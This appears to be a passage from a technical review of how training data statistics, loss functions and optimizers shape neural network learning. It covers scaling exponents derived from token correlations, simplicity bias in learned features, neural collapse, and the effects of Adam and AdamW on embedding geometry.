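Let $C(n)$ be the table of covariances between tokens $n$ places apart. For tokens $\mu$ and $\nu$ it contains the probability of finding $\nu$ exactly $n$ places after $\mu$, minus the product of their separate probabilities. Its largest singular value measures the strongest correlation at that distance, and in text it falls roughly as $n^{-\beta}$. With $D$ tokens of training data, sampling noise in the table is proportional to $D^{-1/2}$. The correlation stands out from the noise only if

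$$n^{-\beta}\gtrsim D^{-1/2},\qquad\text{so the horizon is}\qquad n^*\propto D^{1/(2\beta)}.$$

The gain from looking further back depends on the conditional entropy $H_n$, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the previous $n$. The theory assumes that it approaches its limit as

$$H_n-H_\infty\propto n^{-\gamma}.$$

If a model makes good use of everything within its horizon and nothing beyond it, its loss is about $H_{n^*}$. Inserting the horizon gives

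$$L(D)-H_\infty\propto D^{-\gamma/(2\beta)},\qquad \alpha_D=\frac{\gamma}{2\beta}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured $\beta$ and $\gamma$ for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and for WikiText. They then trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
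| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted $\alpha_D$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured, first 5 points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | not available |

The measured ranges are 95% confidence intervals. On TinyStories, ten times as much data extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and lowers the predicted loss by about a third. Prediction and measurement agree well for both texts, although the TinyStories exponent drifts down as the fit includes more data. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their formula to fail when the horizon approaches the longest context the model can read.

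They also looked separately at the loss for predictions from exactly $n$ previous tokens. If the theory is right, the curves for all $n$ should coincide when $n^\gamma$ times this loss is plotted against $D/n^{2\beta}$, and they largely did. For a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, however, the best match required a $\beta$ of about 0.65 instead of 0.88.

The formula's inputs are not entirely independent of neural networks. $\beta$ comes from counts, but contexts of many tokens are too varied to count, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from the losses of trained models. Several transformers, the recurrent model Mamba and a method based on counting word sequences gave consistent curves, so $\gamma$ is probably a property of the text. For WikiText, the estimate of $\gamma$ uses three points, and the estimate of $\beta$ uses distances up to 32 tokens because the correlations follow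 a different slope beyond that. The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens.

### What the formula assumes about the learner

The formula holds only if the model learns quickly within its horizon. Suppose the error from poor use of nearby tokens falls as $D^{-\delta}$. The slower of the two processes determines the loss, so the complete result is

$$\alpha_D=\min\Big(\delta,\ \frac{\gamma}{2\beta}\Big).$$

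Cagnetta and colleagues checked this on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and $\delta$ was always larger than the predicted 0.185. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and kernel methods, which also do badly on the random hierarchy model. On some artificial hierarchical data, convolutional networks do better than the formula predicts because they treat a pattern the same way wherever it occurs. Learners of a certain kind therefore inherit the exponent from the text, and another architecture could have a different one.

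The complete formula also removes the apparent conflict with the random graphs. In a random walk, the next step depends only on the current node, so a longer horizon brings no gain. Only the process with exponent $\delta$ remains, which is 1 for counting and about 0.75 for the transformers, and this process needs no power law in the data. In text, it seems to run fast enough that the slow decline of the loss comes from long-range correlations and entropies, which do follow power laws.

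The exponents of 0.14 and 0.19 are much lower than the 0.41 that Barkeshli and colleagues found for web text. The texts and context lengths differ, but so do the fitting methods. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines on logarithmic axes without subtracting a constant, which lowered the exponent by nearly half for Pythia. They fitted $\gamma$ the same way, so the prediction and the measurement may agree partly because both leave out the constant. Without that constant, their values also can't rule out a universal exponent of 1/3, even though the two texts gave different results.

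## Structure added by the loss, the optimizer and a preference for simple features

A direct way to test whether learning adds structure is to give a network two equally useful pieces of information and measure how strongly it represents each.

### Equal information, unequal variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs. One output was trained to match a single input (the easy feature), and another to indicate whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). The two features were independent, and each was true half the time. The trained network computed both perfectly on new examples.

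To measure a feature's strength, the researchers reversed the usual linear probe. They predicted the last hidden layer from the feature and calculated how much of the layer's variance the prediction explained. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters that differ only in the easy feature. With only those two components, the network still classifies the easy feature perfectly, but it needs at least four to do better than chance on the hard one.

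Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. It learns the easy feature almost at once, and the variance that feature explains keeps growing long afterwards. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

The rest of the gap arises because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways. A network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "at least one, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Each method produces different intermediate results in the hidden layers, and the simple measure misses much of the variance in these results. When the researchers counted all the variance that depends on the four relevant inputs, and also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared.

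Frequency matters too. Features that were true in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones that were true in 50%. Lampinen and colleagues point out that common features in effect receive more gradient updates. But some of the difference comes from how variance is calculated. A feature that is true with probability $p$ and shifts the representation by a distance $s$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)s^2$, which is $0.25s^2$ for the common feature and $0.09s^2$ for the rare one. The common feature would therefore explain nearly three times as much variance even if both features shifted the representation by the same distance.

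Other architectures and training setups distribute the variance differently. Transformers that predict several features in sequence represent the earlier ones more strongly just before the output. On images of single objects, convolutional networks without residual connections represent colour most strongly, while ResNets, which have such connections, represent shape most strongly. Yet both learn colour fastest and shape slowest. With three objects per image and binary labels, ResNets represent colour and texture more strongly than shape. In the small networks, combining the Adam optimizer with moderate dropout left the hard feature represented slightly more strongly than the easy one by the end of training.

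Learning therefore creates the inequality, relative to how much information each feature carries. But the features differ in another statistic of the data, their correlation with the inputs. The easy feature correlates perfectly with a single input, while the hard one correlates only with the product of all four inputs (coded as −1 and 1) and not with any single input or any product of two or three.

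### Preferences before training

Some features are easier to read from a network than others even before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images in which the colour, shape and texture of an object could each predict the label. When two of these features predicted it equally well, the trained networks mainly represented one of them, colour over shape and shape over texture. Linear probes also read colour most easily from untrained networks, followed by shape and then texture. Sometimes training made the other feature harder to read, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

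A network may even rely more on a simple feature than on a more reliable complex one. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on binary inputs in which a linear feature matched the label 80% of the time and a nonlinear feature matched it 90% of the time, and the network relied more on the linear one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, on an artificial dataset with a linear coordinate and a more complex one, gradient descent makes a network with one hidden layer rely essentially on the linear coordinate alone.

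### Means first, then covariances, then the rest

Networks show the same preference in the order in which they use the statistics of their data. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 photographs and an identical one on images drawn, for each class, from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the real photographs. The Gaussian images looked like coloured fog, yet both networks classified real photographs equally well for about the first 50 training steps. A third network, trained on more realistic images from a generative model that also captured some higher-order statistics, matched the network trained on photographs for about 1,000 steps.

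For a single neuron, they derived the sequence. If $m$ is the difference between the means of two classes and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance within the classes, the weights first point along

$$w\propto m,\qquad\text{then along}\qquad w\propto\Sigma_w^{-1}m,$$

and only later does the fourth-order cumulant correct the direction. An expansion of the activation function explains this. Each further power of the weights in the learning rule brings in an average over one more input, and while the weights are small, their higher powers hardly count. Small random weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because a ResNet that started from weights trained on ImageNet went through the same stages.

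Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited photographs of one class to have the mean and covariance of another, changing the pixels as little as possible. After about 1,000 steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they now matched. Later in training, the networks mostly stopped classifying them this way. The Pythia language models similarly fit the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs.

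Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended the test to larger groups of tokens. They made imitations of Wikipedia text that contain only interactions among a limited number of tokens. A transformer trained on the real text stopped improving on the simplest imitations after about 60 passes through the data but kept improving on those with interactions among more tokens.

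If networks rely on simple statistics early in training, removing those statistics should slow learning. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) found that giving all classes the same mean consistently slowed learning. Equalizing the covariances as well had mixed effects, and some modern networks ended with a lower loss than on the original images. The covariance result is weak evidence against a preference for simple features, because the method that equalizes covariances exactly transforms each class differently. The transformation can reveal the label, and a sufficiently flexible network learns to exploit this.

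Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest instead that perhaps networks simply prefer patterns that occur often, and nature, or the way people collect data, makes low-order patterns common. Lampinen and colleagues' experiment showed that frequency does matter, but it can't be the only cause, because the easy and hard features in that experiment were equally common.

A proof by Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, supports the same conclusion. Each of their artificial inputs contains one direction with extra variance and another that only higher-order statistics reveal. With $d$ input dimensions, a simple denoising network needs roughly on the order of $d$ examples to find the first direction and at least on the order of $d^3$ to find the second using the fourth cumulant. For $d=100$, these differ by a factor of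 10,000, ignoring constants. However, if the hidden variables behind the two directions are correlated, on the order of $d$ examples is enough for both. The preference for low-order statistics therefore comes from the learner, but how many examples it needs to learn the higher orders depends on the structure of the data.

### Why three classes form a triangle

The loss can impose a geometry that doesn't depend on the images. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained 480 image classifiers, using three types of architecture and seven datasets, and kept training them long after they could classify almost every training image correctly.

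In the last hidden layer, the representations of all images in a class converged towards one point, the class mean. With the overall average subtracted, the class means tended towards equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two of the $C$ means. For three classes the cosine is −1/2, so the means form an equilateral triangle. The weight vector used to compute each class's score lined up with that class's mean. Papyan and colleagues named the whole pattern neural collapse. It appeared for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs.

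A short calculation shows why. A large network can place its training images almost anywhere in the last hidden layer, so suppose that it can choose their representations freely. Let $w_k$ be the weight vector of class $k$. An image of class 1 with representation $h$ has the cross-entropy loss

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{-(w_1-w_2)\cdot h}+e^{-(w_1-w_3)\cdot h}\big).$$

Suppose weight decay limits the average squared length of the weight vectors to 1, and likewise for the representations. The loss is convex in $h$, so replacing the representations of all images in a class with their average can't raise the class's total loss. We therefore need only one point $h_k$ per class to find the minimum loss.

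The loss depends only on the margins $(w_i-w_j)\cdot h_i$, and by convexity it is lowest for a given average margin when all six margins are equal. With $\bar w$ as the average weight vector, the average margin is

$$\frac12\sum_{k=1}^{3}(w_k-\bar w)\cdot h_k\ \le\ \frac32 .$$

It reaches 3/2 only if $\bar w=0$ and $h_k=w_k$. With equal margins, the three vectors must then have length 1 and pairwise dot products of −1/2, so they are 120 degrees apart. The loss per image is 0.37, compared with 0.55 for three perpendicular vectors of the same length.

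This calculation used only the images' labels and the equal size of the classes. In the ideal solution, cats are as far from dogs as from trucks. The triangle comes from the loss and the weight decay rather than from the statistics of the images.

### How class sizes and text bring the data back

Unequal classes change the result. Let training minimize the average cross-entropy plus $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the sum of the squared weight vectors and $\tfrac{\mu}{2}$ times the average squared representation. Suppose two rare classes each make up a share $\pi$ of the data and sit at the same point. To separate them, the network has to move their weight vectors by $\pm u$ and their representations by $\pm v$ along some new direction. This lowers the cross-entropy by at most $2\pi uv$ and raises the penalties by $\lambda u^2+\mu\pi v^2$. If

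$$\pi<\lambda\mu,$$

the penalties always outweigh the gain, and the two classes stay merged. With $\lambda\mu=0.01$, two classes with 0.5% of the images each share one point, while two classes with 5% each move apart. The class frequencies, a data statistic, therefore help to determine the shape.

The geometry of a model trained to predict the next word can preserve co-occurrence patterns that fully collapsed classifiers lose. Each image in the argument above has one correct label, but a context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" has several plausible continuations, and a good model's dot products have to match the log odds between them. Two contexts with different odds therefore can't collapse to the same point, even if the same word follows both in the training text. A simplex with a vertex for each of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens wouldn't fit either, since it would need 50,256 dimensions.

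### Where the optimizer applies weight decay

Neural collapse also depends on the optimizer. In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained about 3,900 networks, most of them on small image datasets, varying the optimizer, learning rate, momentum and weight decay. A key difference was how the optimizers apply weight decay. Adam adds it to the gradient before rescaling each weight's step, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately, a method called decoupled decay.

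In a complete collapse, the class weight vectors add up to zero, so their sum is a convenient test for collapse. The cross-entropy gradient for class $k$ is $(p_k-y_k)h$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The $p_k$ and the $y_k$ each add up to 1 across classes, so the gradients add up to zero. With SGD, only weight decay can therefore change the sum of the weight vectors, and Zhao and colleagues prove that weight decay shrinks this sum exponentially.

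Rescaling each weight's gradient separately destroys this cancellation. If the gradients for three classes are −0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, they add up to zero, but their signs add up to 1. An optimizer that uses only the signs, a simplified version of Adam, therefore keeps pushing the sum of the weights across classes away from zero. Zhao and colleagues prove for a simplified model that with decoupled weight decay this sum settles at a nonzero value. If the decay is part of the gradient, the sum first grows and then shrinks, reaching zero if the learning rate falls to zero.

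One set of results, for a ResNet trained on pictures of clothing, shows how the parts of neural collapse respond. Lower values mean a closer approach to collapse:

| Optimizer | Sum of class vectors | Spread within classes | Distance from simplex | Mismatch of weights and means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGD, decoupled decay | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
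| AdamW | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

All four networks fitted the training data almost perfectly. With AdamW, the sum ended far above its starting value, but the spread within classes fell by 97%. The optimizer therefore affects some parts of the pattern much more than others.

With decoupled decay, SGD scored almost as badly as AdamW on the other three measures, although its sum must eventually vanish. Momentum is a likely reason. With a momentum of 0.9, decay inside the gradient accumulates over successive steps and becomes about ten times as strong as decoupled decay with the same setting, so comparisons at equal settings change both the placement of the decay and its strength. Zhao and colleagues also found two SGD runs with different momentum that reached almost the same training loss but differed considerably in geometry, so the loss alone isn't enough to tell how far collapse has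 gone.

### Word vectors pushed to one side

The loss can make word vectors cluster on one side of the origin, as they do in many models. Word2vec usually compares each real word pair with several random ones, a method called negative sampling. With $k$ random pairs per real pair, the ideal dot product of a word vector and a context vector is the pair's PMI minus $\ln k$. For $k=5$ this lowers every dot product by about 1.6, which the model can achieve by giving all word vectors a shared component and all context vectors one in the opposite direction.

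Mimno and Thompson reported in 2017 that word vectors trained with negative sampling occupy a narrow cone pointing away from the context vectors. The concentration depended on the ratio of real to random pairs, and related methods without negative sampling didn't necessarily produce it. The subtracted constant is the same for common and rare words, so this mechanism doesn't require Zipf's law.

In language models, the optimizer can have a similar effect, for the same reason that AdamW disturbs neural collapse. For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies of 80%, 10% and 10%, and the model starts by giving each a probability of one third. In a coordinate where every context has the value 1, the average gradients for the three tokens are −0.47, 0.23 and 0.23, which cancel. Adam divides each by the typical size of that token's gradients, 0.61 for the common token and 0.38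 for the rare ones, which gives −0.76, 0.61 and 0.61. These add up to 0.47 instead of zero, so the average of the three tokens' vectors drifts.

If the tokens were equally common, the divisors would be equal and the drift would disappear. It would also disappear with plain gradient descent. Adam and unequal token frequencies therefore produce the drift together. In 2025, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk proposed Coupled Adam, which replaces each token's divisor with the average over the vocabulary. This restores the cancellation without changing the text, and they found that it made the embeddings less lopsided.

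### Coordinates that stand out

In many transformers, a few coordinates of the representations have much larger values than the rest. This is surprising because the main pathway between layers has no preferred axes. One could rotate all the representations, adjust the weights to match and get essentially the same predictions.

The direction of a gradient descent step doesn't depend on the choice of axes, but the direction of an Adam step does, because Adam rescales each coordinate separately. For a gradient of (3, 4), Adam's first step points along (1, 1), about 8 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), the step points exactly along it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah investigated the outlying coordinates in 2023 and provisionally attributed them to this rescaling, after ruling out layer normalization and rounding errors. The rescaling argument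 doesn't involve word frequencies, so Adam can favour particular coordinates without Zipf's law, though Zipf's law could still affect how large the outliers become.

Muon, the newer optimizer from the experiments on number embeddings, doesn't depend on the axes in this way. It makes all singular values of an update roughly equal and keeps the singular vectors, so rotating the axes rotates the update with them. In theory, it shouldn't favour individual coordinates in the matrices it trains. We can't confirm this for token embeddings from the number experiments, because Muon didn't train the embeddings there.
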